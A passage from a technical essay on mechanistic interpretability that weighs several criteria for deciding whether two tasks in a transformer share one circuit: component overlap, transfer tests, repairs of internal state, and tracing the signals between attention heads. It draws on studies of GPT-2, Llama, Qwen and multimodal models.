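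Still, the researchers could answer their question because everyone agreed that the unit was the neuron. Nobody has to choose a threshold to decide where one leech neuron ends and the next begins. Interpretability researchers have not agreed on a unit, and if the units are large, different tasks will almost automatically share them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that two tasks that rely on different features in one MLP block will both count as using that block.

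Even in the leech, behaviours that share a neuron may use it in different ways. *Anatomy and activity patterns in a multifunctional motor neuron*, by Ashaber, Tomina and colleagues, describes a leech motor neuron that plays three very different roles in three behaviours without any rewiring of its connections. Recordings also show only that a cell is active during a behaviour, not that the behaviour depends on it. In a transformer, researchers can check both activity and dependence, and the two checks sometimes disagree.

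### Names and coloured objects

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares IOI with a task called Colored Objects. Each Colored Objects prompt gives a solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small, preferred the right name on every IOI prompt but gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. It always answered with one of the three listed colours, so guessing among them would have scored about 33%.

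The two circuits were found with path patching, which copies a head's output from a run with a different answer but lets the change reach only a chosen later part of the model. The search started with heads that affect the output directly, then moved to heads that affect those heads, and so on backward. Keeping the top 2% of heads at each stage gave 29 heads for IOI and 28 for Colored Objects. The circuits share 25 of the 32 heads that appear in either one, an overlap of 0.78.

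The circuits begin and end similarly. Early heads detect a repetition, such as the second mention of "John" or of "pencil", and late heads copy a name or a colour to the output. They differ in the middle. For IOI, three inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, and a "negative" copying head lowers that name's score directly. For Colored Objects, three other heads gather information about which object the question concerns and steer the copying heads toward its colour. Blocking these three heads from attending to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, close to guessing. Doing the same to three random nearby heads made no difference.

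Some other pairs of tasks in the same model overlap much less than 0.78. The circuit for completing the end year of a war shared only four of its 18 components with the Colored Objects circuit and three with the IOI circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities shared four of its 16 components with both. So at this level of detail, the test separates some tasks from others in this model.

The three inhibition heads were active on Colored Objects, but Merullo and colleagues didn't count them as shared between the tasks because they didn't contribute to the right answer. The heads attended to colour words but spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike, so their output didn't help the copying heads. Replacing that output with output from another prompt improved performance by 1% to 3%. If activity were the standard, as it was for the leech researchers, these three heads would count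 as shared and the overlap would rise to 28 / 32, or 0.88.

### Repairing the state

If the inhibition heads worked but attended to the wrong words, making them attend to the right ones should help. The researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative copying head to put half of their attention on each of the two colours that were wrong answers, without changing any weights. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

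This is the clearest model we have of one circuit in a bad state. The parts are present and connected, but the values passing through them are wrong, and correcting those values produces the right behaviour.

Some of the improvement is weak evidence, because the negative copying head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so aiming it at the wrong colours will raise accuracy almost regardless of how the rest of the model works. Intervening on that head alone brought accuracy to 78.1%. Intervening on the inhibition heads alone brought accuracy to 81.5%, which is better evidence because these heads have little direct effect on the output and work through the copying heads. In response, the copying heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, by 8.7 percentage points on average, and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. The same interaction occurs in IOI, so it apparently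 works for colours as well as names.

A larger problem is that aiming heads at the two wrong colours requires knowing the right one, so the intervention supplies the answer. It shows that the later part of the circuit works on Colored Objects when it gets a good signal, but not that the earlier part can produce one.

Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 medium can't put its inhibition heads into the correct state by itself, because information about which object the question concerns may not be ready when those heads run. The layer numbers make this plausible, since the heads that gather the information are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. If the researchers are right, perhaps no prompt of this kind could produce the correct state, and only an experimenter could. We could then say just as fairly that GPT-2 medium has the second half of a good circuit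 for the task and lacks the first half. "One circuit in a bad state" is a more informative description when the model can reach the good state by itself.

### Weak states and switched states

A repair that doesn't supply the answer would avoid this objection, and Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to one in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They studied 17 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital, and prompted for each with either an instruction or a list of solved examples. Accuracy varied a great deal with the wording. For antonyms, it could differ by a factor of four between prompts about the same words.

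In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers found heads whose outputs, when converted into words, describe the task. For antonyms, the words include "opposite" and "reverse". On average, the two prompt styles shared 73% of these heads for a given task. Prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer of the heads, and less strongly. The researchers then averaged the heads' outputs over prompts the model had got right, scaled up the average and inserted it into prompts the model had got wrong. This fixed some of the failures. An average over many different questions contains mostly information about the task and very little about any particular answer, so in the cases that were fixed, the model must already have been able to work out the answer once it had the task information.

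Activating these heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so for some tasks they are only part of the explanation. Earlier work had traced a second kind of internal task representation, the function vector, to mostly different heads for the two prompting styles. An instruction and a list of examples can therefore share most of one set of heads and few of another. Shared heads also don't always do the same thing. One head produced words related to cities on the capitals task and words related to companies on a task about who makes a product.

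In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) switched the task by changing only activations. Their prompts stated whether each of three connections in a small graph was present, then asked about the first fact or the second. They averaged the model's early activations for each question, using graphs where both questions have the same answer, and took the difference between the averages. Adding this difference to a run with the first question made the model respond as if it had been asked the second. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, this edit switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two questions have opposite answers, while random edits switched none.

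After the edit, the same later heads responded to a different fact. In one Gemma head, the share of the response that came from the second fact rose by 97 percentage points. This is close to what the fixed-structure view predicts, since the weights and the prompt stayed the same while the internal state determined which task the model did.

It does not show which components make up the circuit, though. Restoring either of two chosen heads to its pre-edit output undid less than 2% of the switch. The heads reflected the change of task very clearly, but neither was responsible for much of it. In a separate comparison of two written instructions, the same disturbance to one head affected later heads differently under each instruction. A list of shared heads shows neither how much each head contributes nor how it affects later heads. Whether different signals into the same heads make two circuits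 is the subject of another view.

### When the same work uses different heads

Tests for shared components give less consistent results in larger models. In a preliminary analysis, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on IOI with the ten for Colored Objects. In GPT-2 large, five of the 15 distinct heads were on both lists, an overlap of 0.33. In GPT-2 XL, the lists had no heads in common.

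Taken literally, this means that GPT-2 medium mostly uses one circuit for the two tasks and GPT-2 XL uses two. But the researchers found that on both tasks in GPT-2 XL, four heads on the IOI list copy words and one does the reverse. They suggest that larger models have more ways to do the same work, so two tasks are less likely to depend most on exactly the same heads.

A list of the most important heads can miss sharing between tasks because a head that does the same job in two tasks may rank fourth on one and twelfth on the other. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports something similar for contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different relations returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly included a common part that had an effect across families of relations. The differences between families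 mostly adjusted how this common part behaved.

Someone who holds the fixed-structure view can accept all of this, but has to say what is fixed. If it is particular heads, GPT-2 XL is at least a partial exception to the sharing found in GPT-2 medium. If it is functions such as copying, looking for shared components no longer tests the view.

### Digits, number words and months

Sharing is easier to find when tasks are more alike. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) had GPT-2 small continue sequences of digits, number words and months. They put the sequences inside ordinary text, as in "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March", and used only the numbers 1 to 12 so that all three tasks would match. They then removed components one at a time, putting one back whenever performance fell below 80% of the full model's.

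Several heads appeared in all three circuits. The table shows how much performance fell when the researchers removed each of four heads from a circuit.

| Head | Apparent role | Digits | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 4 | Detects members that are in sequence | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| Layer 7, head 11 | Brings this information to the last position | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Layer 9, head 1 | Attends to the latest member and promotes the next | 35% | 28% | 43% |
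| Layer 1, head 5 | Detects members of the same kind | 28% | 19% | Not reported |

The step from one member to the next seems to happen mainly in the MLP block of layer 9. For most prompts, the right answer became the model's top prediction only after this block, and removing the block reduced performance by more than 90%.

The result resembles the leech's, with a core that all three behaviours use and other parts that matter for only some of them. Lan and colleagues describe it as a shared sub-circuit within three circuits, which seems right, though it means that neither "one circuit" nor "three circuits" describes the whole result. They also note that several slightly different circuits perform about equally well on the same task, so a difference of one head is a poor reason to say that months have their own circuit.

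They found a similar core in Llama-2-7B, a much larger model, and tested whether it matters for arithmetic. Removing the heads they had found for continuing sequences made the model fail on 92% to 100% of the double-digit additions and subtractions they tried, compared with 20% to 33% when they removed random heads. They take this as evidence that the tasks share circuits, and it may be. But each full circuit in this model had 80 to 100 components, and removing the important heads from sets that large could disable many other abilities too. The result therefore supports sharing only to the extent that unrelated abilities survive.

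### When every head is shared

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) casts doubt mainly on the last step in the argument, from shared parts to a shared mechanism. The paper re-examines the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which is usually described as finding the name that occurs twice, suppressing it and outputting the other one. It tests this description with prompts in which both names occur at least twice. A DoubleIO prompt mentions Mary a second time between the trip to the store and John giving the drink, for instance by saying that Mary was happy. A TripleIO prompt adds another sentence about Mary.

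If the model worked only as described, it would have no basis for choosing between the names on DoubleIO and would score the wrong name higher on TripleIO. It still scored Mary higher on both, but by a smaller margin than before. The original circuit, with everything outside it ablated, did better than the full model. The scores below are the usual logit differences.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit score / model score |
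|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

Judging by the third column alone, the mechanism appears to carry over to the new prompts almost perfectly. The heads also seem to confirm this, since most of them attended to the same kinds of words inside the isolated circuit as on ordinary prompts, with differences of around 0.05 or less.

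But the isolated circuit succeeds for a reason that doesn't apply to the full model. The circuit specifies which positions its heads read from. On ordinary prompts only the giver's name is repeated, so the circuit lets the repetition-detecting heads receive input only from the second "John". The test replaces all other inputs to those heads with averages, which on a DoubleIO prompt erases the evidence that "Mary" is repeated too. The inhibition heads then receive a signal only about John and steer the copying heads away from him, so the circuit answers correctly.

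Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, where S2 is the second mention of the subject, John. In the full model, for example, one inhibition head divides its attention about evenly between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, the same head gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary". Two other inhibition heads attend much more to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still tends to get the answer right.

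The researchers then searched for circuits on the new prompts from scratch and found the same 26 heads every time. The original circuit has 110 connections. The DoubleIO circuit has all of these plus 10 more, and the TripleIO circuit has all of them plus 20. The overlap with the original is therefore 1 for heads in both circuits, and for connections it is 0.92 for DoubleIO and 0.85 for TripleIO. The DoubleIO circuit scored 1.62, below the full model's 2.12, whereas the original circuit had scored above the full model.

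All three kinds of prompt use one circuit if we identify circuits by their components, and the claim that they share the same heads is well supported. But this doesn't tell us how the model chooses the name. "Suppress the repeated name" explains the answer on ordinary prompts but not on DoubleIO, where both names are repeated, so we need a different account of what the same 26 heads do together. The isolated circuit's good performance doesn't provide that account, because the ablation can create a way of getting the answer that the full model never uses.

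A defender of the view could reply that a circuit includes its connections, and that the connections did change. They did in the graph that Nainani and colleagues drew, which has separate connections for separate token positions. All the new connections run from another mention of Mary's name into heads that were already there. In a graph without positions, they would merge with the existing ones, and the three circuits would be identical. The defender could also say that the extra connections are part of the circuit on ordinary prompts but have no second "Mary" to carry information about, in which case only the state has changed.

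On DoubleIO prompts, the full model also did better when the recipient's name came first. The researchers traced this to a head in layer 2 that attends mostly after whichever name appears first, and so seems to influence which of the two repetitions the later heads suppress. The head is in the circuit for both orders, so counting shared heads gives one circuit and misses the difference in what that head passes on.

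## The view that two circuits are one if each can do the other's work

GPT-2 small uses the same 26 heads whether an IOI prompt repeats one name or both, but we can't tell from the list of heads how the model chooses between the names. One response is to compare what circuits can do instead of which parts they contain. A circuit found on one set of inputs transfers to another set if it does about as well there as the circuit found on that set. On this view, two circuits are one if each transfers to the other's inputs.

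The main argument for this test is that overlap counts every shared connection equally. Suppose two circuits have ten connections each and share nine, for an overlap of 9 / 11, or 0.82. If the unshared connection in each carries the information that determines the answer, neither circuit can do the other's task. Now suppose they share only one connection, for an overlap of 1 / 19, or 0.05. If that connection accounts for nearly all of each circuit's performance, each may do the other's task almost perfectly.

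Hanna and colleagues argue that a measure of similarity should reflect whether two tasks rely on the same parts to the same extent. In principle, researchers could weight each shared part by its importance, but the fast methods for estimating importance are better at ranking parts than at measuring how much each one matters. Testing whether one task's circuit can do the other task needs no such weights, because losing an important connection lowers a circuit's score more than losing a minor one.

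### Grammar tasks and reasoning tasks

Some neuroscientists hold that the human brain has a language network separate from the regions that handle reasoning and world knowledge. Hanna and colleagues looked for a similar division in five language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They found circuits for five "formal" tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented word, and for several "functional" ones, including IOI and naming capital cities.

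| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

The circuits for formal tasks overlap with each other barely more than they overlap with the circuits for functional tasks. An algorithm that grouped tasks by overlap put three grammar tasks with the task of completing a war's end year, and put naming a category ("Roses are a type of flower") with IOI. When it grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, it put all five formal tasks together, separate from the functional ones. The separation was even clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole heads and MLP blocks instead of connections.

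This is evidence that transfer detects something that overlap misses, but the transfer scores are low. The median is 0.11, meaning that a circuit for one formal task typically recovers about a ninth of the model's performance on another. If two circuits are one only when each can perform the other's task, the formal tasks mostly have separate circuits, though these are somewhat less separate from each other than from the circuits for functional tasks.

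The study also shows that shared parts can be weak evidence that two circuits are the same. Every circuit contained every MLP block, and most of the connections common to all the circuits ran between these blocks. A researcher who counted only MLP blocks would conclude that verb agreement and naming a capital city use exactly the same parts.

### Ten ways to edit a string

It is hard to know how much the circuits for IOI and for capitals should have in common. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) used tasks with obvious relations. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings of symbols. "Copy" returns the string unchanged, "echo" adds its last symbol again, "repeat" returns the string twice and "swap" exchanges its first and last symbols. For each operation, they searched for a small set of internal values that would preserve the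 model's output when every other value was fixed at its average for that operation.

The circuits for echo, repeat and swap could all copy, but the copy circuit could do none of their tasks well. The copy circuit was also the smallest of the ten and was mostly contained in the others. This makes sense, because echo, repeat and swap each involve copying and something more.

Overlap was a worse guide. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift (which moves the first symbol to the end) overlapped by 0.36 to 0.42, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for most pairs, but they transferred less well than other circuits. The swap circuit reversed 27% of strings correctly, and the reverse circuit got only 1% of swaps right.

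The experiment also shows that a transfer score can mislead. On the swap task, the copy circuit scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 that compares its predictions with the full model's, but it scored only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping require different symbols. Swapping a string of five symbols leaves the middle three in place, so a circuit that only copies gets those right. The 0.64 therefore reflects how similar the tasks are, and is almost no evidence about whether the circuit can swap. This could happen with any pair of similar tasks, so a fair test should score only the positions where the right answers differ.

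The other problem is the ablation. When Mondorf and colleagues ran the copy circuit on swap prompts, they kept everything outside it at its average for copy prompts. Those averages may contain information that the task is copying, so the circuit might copy partly because the rest of the network is in a copying state. They observe that a circuit's behaviour depends on what it leaves out as well as what it includes. With zeros in place of averages, the pattern of transfer among copy, echo, repeat and the other single-string operations no longer appeared.

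Transfer is supposed to help us tell a different circuit from a different state of the same circuit, but the test itself has to put the rest of the network in some state. Hanna and colleagues take the activations outside the circuit from another prompt for the task being tested. This avoids imposing the wrong task, but it may overstate what the circuit can do by itself, since those activations can carry information about which task is being tested.

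### 136 pairs of variants

The tasks so far differ in what the model has to do. Rai and colleagues instead compared variants of the same task, where a single circuit would seem most likely. They wrote 32 variants of IOI, entity binding, addition and sequence completion (continuing a repeating list of names). An IOI variant might have three people instead of two, or "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. They compared only variants that differ in one respect and excluded tasks that a model performed too poorly on, leaving 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

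For each variant, they found a circuit from 600 prompts, keeping the 5% of connections that ranked as most important, and tested it on 200 others. The shortfall from using variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$ is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = F(C_j, D_j) - F(C_i, D_j),$$

where $F(C, D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on test prompts $D$. If $j$'s own circuit scores 0.90 on $j$'s prompts and $i$'s circuit scores 0.75, the shortfall is 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

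Some shortfalls would occur by chance, because 200 prompts are only a sample. To estimate how large these might be, the researchers resampled a variant's test prompts twice, with replacement, and recorded how much the same circuit's faithfulness differed between the two resamples. They did this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the variant's noise floor. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 5.6 points.

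In one case the floor was about 122 points, because the fully ablated model scored nearly as well as the full model. Calculating faithfulness involves dividing by the gap between these two scores, so the result is unstable when the gap is tiny. The researchers excluded the pair, which would otherwise have passed the test whatever the circuits did.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
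|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

If being one circuit requires transfer in both directions, 93 of the 136 pairs use two circuits, even though each pair poses what people would call the same task. That proportion is weak evidence about tasks in general, because 101 of the pairs come from entity binding. The differences between tasks are more informative. Making the repeated list harder to follow never caused transfer to fail, but replacing names with letters in IOI made it fail in both directions in all three models.

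The results confirm that measuring overlap is a poor substitute for testing transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and three numbers had an overlap of 0.36, but on each variant the two circuits had the same score to two decimal places. Two of the entity-binding circuits in Qwen had a higher overlap, 0.46, but failed to transfer in either direction, falling short by 54 points in one.

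### What the test says about ABBA and BABA

Rai and colleagues tested the two word orders of IOI, among other pairs. In each cell below, the first score is for the circuit found on the other word order, and the second is for the word order's own circuit.

| Model | BABA circuit on ABBA prompts | ABBA circuit on BABA prompts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 (own circuit 0.59) | 0.52 (own circuit 0.85) | One way |
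| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01 (own circuit 0.85) | 0.85 (own circuit 0.99) | One way |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.95 (own circuit 0.96) | 0.86 (own circuit 0.90) | Both ways |

By this test, Qwen uses one circuit for both word orders and the other two models do not. The answer can vary between models, since they may well work differently, but the scores suggest a less interesting explanation for the one-way results. In GPT-2 small, the ABBA circuit recovers only 0.59 of the model's performance on ABBA prompts, so the BABA circuit has a low score to match. In Llama, the BABA circuit outscores the ABBA circuit even on ABBA prompts. The search on ABBA prompts evidently missed connections that help with those prompts, so it is hard to see why its result should count as *the* ABBA circuit.

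One-way transfer can therefore mean that the circuit search happened to work better on one dataset. The noise floor doesn't account for this, because it measures variation in the test prompts and treats the circuits as fixed. When Rai and colleagues found a circuit from each half of one variant's prompts, the two circuits' overlap was only 0.58, not much higher than the median for circuits from different variants. Testing how well two such circuits transfer to each other would give a stricter floor. That floor might remove some of the seven two-way failures, since three exceeded the present floor by two points or less in their weaker direction.

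What counts as doing the work is also ambiguous. A circuit can fail the test by scoring too low but not by scoring too high. One with a faithfulness of 1.2 passes, even if it outscores the full model only because the ablation hides a complication, as it did for the isolated IOI circuit on prompts with two repeated names. Transfer shows that a circuit *can* do a task, but the full model may do it in another way.

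### One circuit from two unrelated tasks

Rai and colleagues make a related point using Llama, whose circuits for addition and entity binding can't do each other's work (the transfer scores are −0.17 and 0.12). They made a dataset that was half addition and half binding, and used it to search for one circuit of the usual size.

The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition, as high as the circuit found on addition alone. It scored 0.70 on binding, higher than the 0.60 scored by the circuit found on binding alone. Someone who saw only this circuit and its scores might conclude that the model uses one mechanism to add numbers and keep track of boxes.

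The mixed circuit's connections suggest otherwise. Of these, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. All three circuits have the same number of connections, so the mixed circuit contains 43% of the addition circuit, yet it adds just as well. Over half of the addition circuit was apparently unnecessary for addition, which left room for most of the binding circuit.

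A faithful circuit need not be a single mechanism, since the whole network is also faithful on every task. The experiment shows that this remains true even for circuits with only 5% of the connections. The dataset doesn't need to mix the tasks evenly. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on 40% IOI prompts and 60% sequence completion did IOI as well as one found on IOI alone.

The result depends partly on the search method. With a cruder way of estimating importance, the mixed circuit for addition and binding scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on binding, so it was largely an addition circuit. The mixing effect appeared in seven of the nine task pairs tested that way, and in all ten tested with the better method. Rai and colleagues claim only that mixing can happen, which is enough for their argument, because if a mixture can be faithful, faithfulness alone can't rule one out.

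Mondorf and colleagues joined the circuits for two string operations, repeat and reverse, and the combined circuit performed a third operation, echo, correctly 78% of the time. On its own, the repeat circuit got echo right 6% of the time, and the reverse circuit never did. Nobody had searched for an echo circuit here. The full model almost always gets echo right, but the combined circuit's success doesn't show that the model does so by combining its parts for repeating and reversing.

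These cases show why the view has to require transfer in both directions. The mixed circuit can do the work of both the addition circuit and the binding circuit. If transfer in one direction were enough, the mixed circuit would count as the same circuit as each of them, and so would the whole network.

### Neighbours that transfer and ends that don't

Being the same circuit should be symmetric and transitive. If A is the same circuit as B, then B is the same as A, and if B is also the same as C, then A is the same as C. Transfer works in only one direction in 86 of the 136 pairs, so it isn't symmetric. Requiring transfer in both directions guarantees symmetry but not transitivity.

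The problem appears in entity-binding prompts that list eight boxes, where Rai and colleagues found a separate circuit for questions about each position in the list. In Qwen, the circuits for neighbouring positions overlap by 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and last positions overlap by 0.41. The circuit for position 1 scores 0.80 on its own questions but only 0.27 on questions about position 8, where that position's own circuit scores 0.93. The circuit for position 8 has no such shortfall on questions about position 1, where it scores 1.22.

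Llama gives a cleaner test, because there the two ends fail in both directions.

| Position asked about | Its own circuit | Circuit for the position before | Circuit for position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

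Each circuit does the work of either neighbouring position with a shortfall of at most 10 points. The noise floors reported for this task and model are between 9 and 13 points, so these differences are about what chance could produce. If we therefore count neighbours as the same circuit, the circuits for positions 1 through 8 must all be the same. But the circuit for position 1 falls 39 points short on position 8, and the circuit for position 8 falls 18 points short on position 1, so the same test also makes those two circuits different.

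Any rule that treats things as the same when they differ by less than some amount has this problem, in transformers or elsewhere. Neighbouring shades on a paint chart, for example, can look identical while the shades at the ends are obviously different. Better data would lower the noise floor, and some neighbouring circuits might then fail the test. That would give us more circuits, but it wouldn't explain why such small differences should count.

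The scores show no natural place to divide the series. Rai and colleagues also sorted prompts by which connections matter for each one, without giving the algorithm the position each prompt was about. In Qwen, one cluster consisted entirely of prompts about position 1 and another almost entirely of prompts about position 8, while prompts about the six middle positions were scattered across the other clusters. So there is good evidence that the ends of the series differ, but not that the model has eight circuits or any other definite number.

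### Whether one circuit contains the other

A defender of the transfer test could say that one-way transfer shows containment rather than sameness. If the repeat circuit can copy but the copy circuit can't repeat, perhaps the repeat circuit contains the copy circuit. In the network that returns the larger of two numbers, for example, the full set of four connections handles both inputs, while the two that start from $b$ handle only one. Containment doesn't have to be symmetric, so the 86 one-way pairs would no longer be a problem.

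This works well for the string operations, where the copy circuit is small and lies mostly inside the others. It fits Rai and colleagues' variants less well. They keep 5% of the model's connections in every circuit, so all the circuits for a given model are the same size and none can lie strictly inside another. At most, one circuit could contain the essential part of the other. Rai and colleagues leave this open, and say a one-way result might equally come from two distinct mechanisms that partly overlap.

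Researchers can test for containment directly by letting circuits differ in size and measuring what share of one lies within the other. Hanna and colleagues did this with circuits cut at 85% faithfulness and found that large circuits covered much of the small ones, regardless of the tasks. The circuit for naming categories, a formal task, covered many of the functional circuits well, even though recalling a capital does not seem to be part of knowing that a rose is a flower. Containment of parts may therefore reflect little more than size.

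One-way transfer also doesn't behave like containment. If A contains B and B contains C, then A contains C. In the Llama table, each circuit can do the next position's work to within about the noise. If that meant each circuit contained whatever the next one needs, the circuit for position 1 would contain what position 8 needs, and it clearly doesn't. It is reasonable to say instead that each Llama circuit contains *most* of what the next one needs, with losses that can add up along the list, but this replaces the question of how many circuits there are with one about how much each can do.

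### Exchanging the parts that handle pictures and text

A transfer test can use just part of a circuit. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested sections of circuits separately in three models that accept both images and text. They posed five tasks in both forms, such as counting bananas in a written list or in a picture. Each prompt has data (the list or the picture), a question about the data, and a final position where the model produces its answer.

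The circuits for pictures and text shared 18% of their components on average. The overlap was close to zero for the positions that hold the data, 38% for the answer, and only 12% for the question, even though the question's wording was nearly the same in both forms. The researchers adjusted these figures for the overlap expected between random circuits of the same sizes. By this measure, the models have largely separate circuits for pictures and text.

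The researchers then exchanged sections between the circuits, and it is important to be clear about what they exchanged. A circuit is in effect a list of components that escape ablation. Take a prompt with a written list of objects. In the ordinary test of the text circuit, the components on its list keep the values that the model computes from this prompt, and all other components get their values from a prompt with a different answer. In the exchange, the researchers replaced the part of the list that covers the question with the corresponding part of the *image* circuit's list. Different components now escaped ablation at those positions, but they still computed their values from the written prompt. No activation moved from a picture to a text. (Moving activations between formats is a different experiment and tests something else.)

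Nikankin and colleagues scored the results on a scale where 0 is what a random section of the same size achieves and 1 is the original circuit's faithfulness. Swapping the sections that process the question or produce the answer made little difference, but swapping the sections that process the data lowered the score to the level of random components. If two circuits are one when each can do the other's work, these models use the same circuitry for both forms when reading the question and producing the answer, but different circuits when taking in the data. Testing each section is more informative than a single verdict on the whole circuit because it locates the difference between the forms.

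Nikankin and colleagues conclude that different components do similar work at the question and answer positions. That may be right, but perhaps the few components that the two lists share produce most of the effect, and the many that differ hardly matter. An overlap of 12% is compatible with this because overlap counts components regardless of how much they matter, which makes it a poor measure in general. Removing the shared components from both sections and repeating the exchange would help to decide between the two explanations. If the scores stayed high, the models would have two sets of components for one job, whereas if the scores collapsed, the models would have one set, and the low overlap would come from counting components that make little difference.

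### Giving the model its own later activations

The three models generally do better with text than with pictures, and the exchange suggests that the cause is in how they process the data. Nikankin and colleagues compared the activations for a picture with those for the matching text at each layer. The two became more alike in later layers, but by then the model had already moved much of the information from the data to later positions, so the picture may reach a usable form too late.

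To test this, they ran the model on a picture and saved the activations at the picture's positions in a later layer. They then ran the same prompt again and inserted those activations at the same positions in an earlier layer. This method, called back-patching, gives the rest of the model the more text-like version of the picture from the start. Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap with text.

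Some of this gain may instead come from the extra layers of processing that back-patching gives the model, or from the researchers trying many combinations of layers and reporting the best. As a control, they applied a similar procedure to the written prompts, where there should be less to correct. The gains were smaller in about 79% of cases, which supports their explanation but doesn't rule out the other two.

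Back-patching changes the model's state but not its weights. It also doesn't supply the answer, which makes it better evidence in this respect than the repair of GPT-2 medium's inhibition heads, where the experimenter had to know which colours were wrong. Part of the trouble with pictures thus seems to be a bad state that the model's own later activations can correct, even though almost entirely different components process pictures and text. The two descriptions are compatible here, because the models have separate circuits for taking in the data, and the one for pictures delivers its result too late for the parts that both forms can use.

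The gains ranged from 17.8 points for one model judging the mood of a scene to 0.3 for another recalling facts about a pictured person or landmark. No model gained more than 2.4 points on recalling facts. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that processing at the question positions may also need to improve for that task, even though exchanging the sections at those positions had little effect. Both can be true, because two sets of components can work equally well even if neither works well enough for the task.

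## The view that the information passed between parts decides

Exchanging lists of components, as Nikankin and colleagues did, shows which components can do a job but not what information passes between them. On another view, that information decides whether two circuits are the same. An attention head is then like a subroutine in a computer program, which different parts of the program can call for different purposes. If two circuits consist of the same heads but those heads receive different signals, the circuits are different mechanisms. (A signal is the part of one component's output that a later component reads and acts on.)

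Some heads behave much like subroutines. Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found a small number of heads that select the list items meeting a condition, such as being a fruit. The condition is contained in the head's query, the vector it compares with earlier positions. The researchers could copy this query from one prompt into another to apply the same condition to a different list, even one in a different format or language.

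But the comparison with subroutines doesn't obviously support the view. A program may call the same sorting routine on a list of names and then on a list of prices, and a programmer would describe this as one routine called with different arguments. Someone who holds the view has to explain why a different signal between the parts makes a different circuit when a different argument doesn't make a different routine.

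### Tracing a single prompt

Franco and colleagues find the signals behind a single prompt from one run of the model. Take a head that attends strongly from one position to another, such as from the final "to" of an IOI prompt to "Mary". The head's QK matrix, Ω, gives this pair of positions a score. Leaving aside scaling and position encoding, the score is

$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_d)(v_k \cdot x_s),$$

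where $x_d$ is the vector at "to" and $x_s$ is the vector at "Mary". The right-hand side comes from the singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece is a channel with a strength $\sigma_k$ and two directions, $u_k$ for the position that attends and $v_k$ for the position it reads from. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels.

Suppose a channel has a strength of 2, the vector at "to" has 1.5 of the channel's first direction, and the vector at "Mary" has 1 of its second. The channel then adds 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3 to the score. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can divide the 1.5 among the earlier components that wrote it. If three components wrote 1, 0.35 and 0.15, they contributed 2, 0.7 and 0.3 to the score. Every combination of an earlier component and a channel is a candidate signal, so a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has about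 7,500 candidates.

Franco and colleagues rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight rather than on the score, because a candidate that raises the scores of all positions equally leaves the attention weights unchanged. They then remove candidates from the top of the list until the attention weight falls below a threshold, and the removed candidates are the signals.

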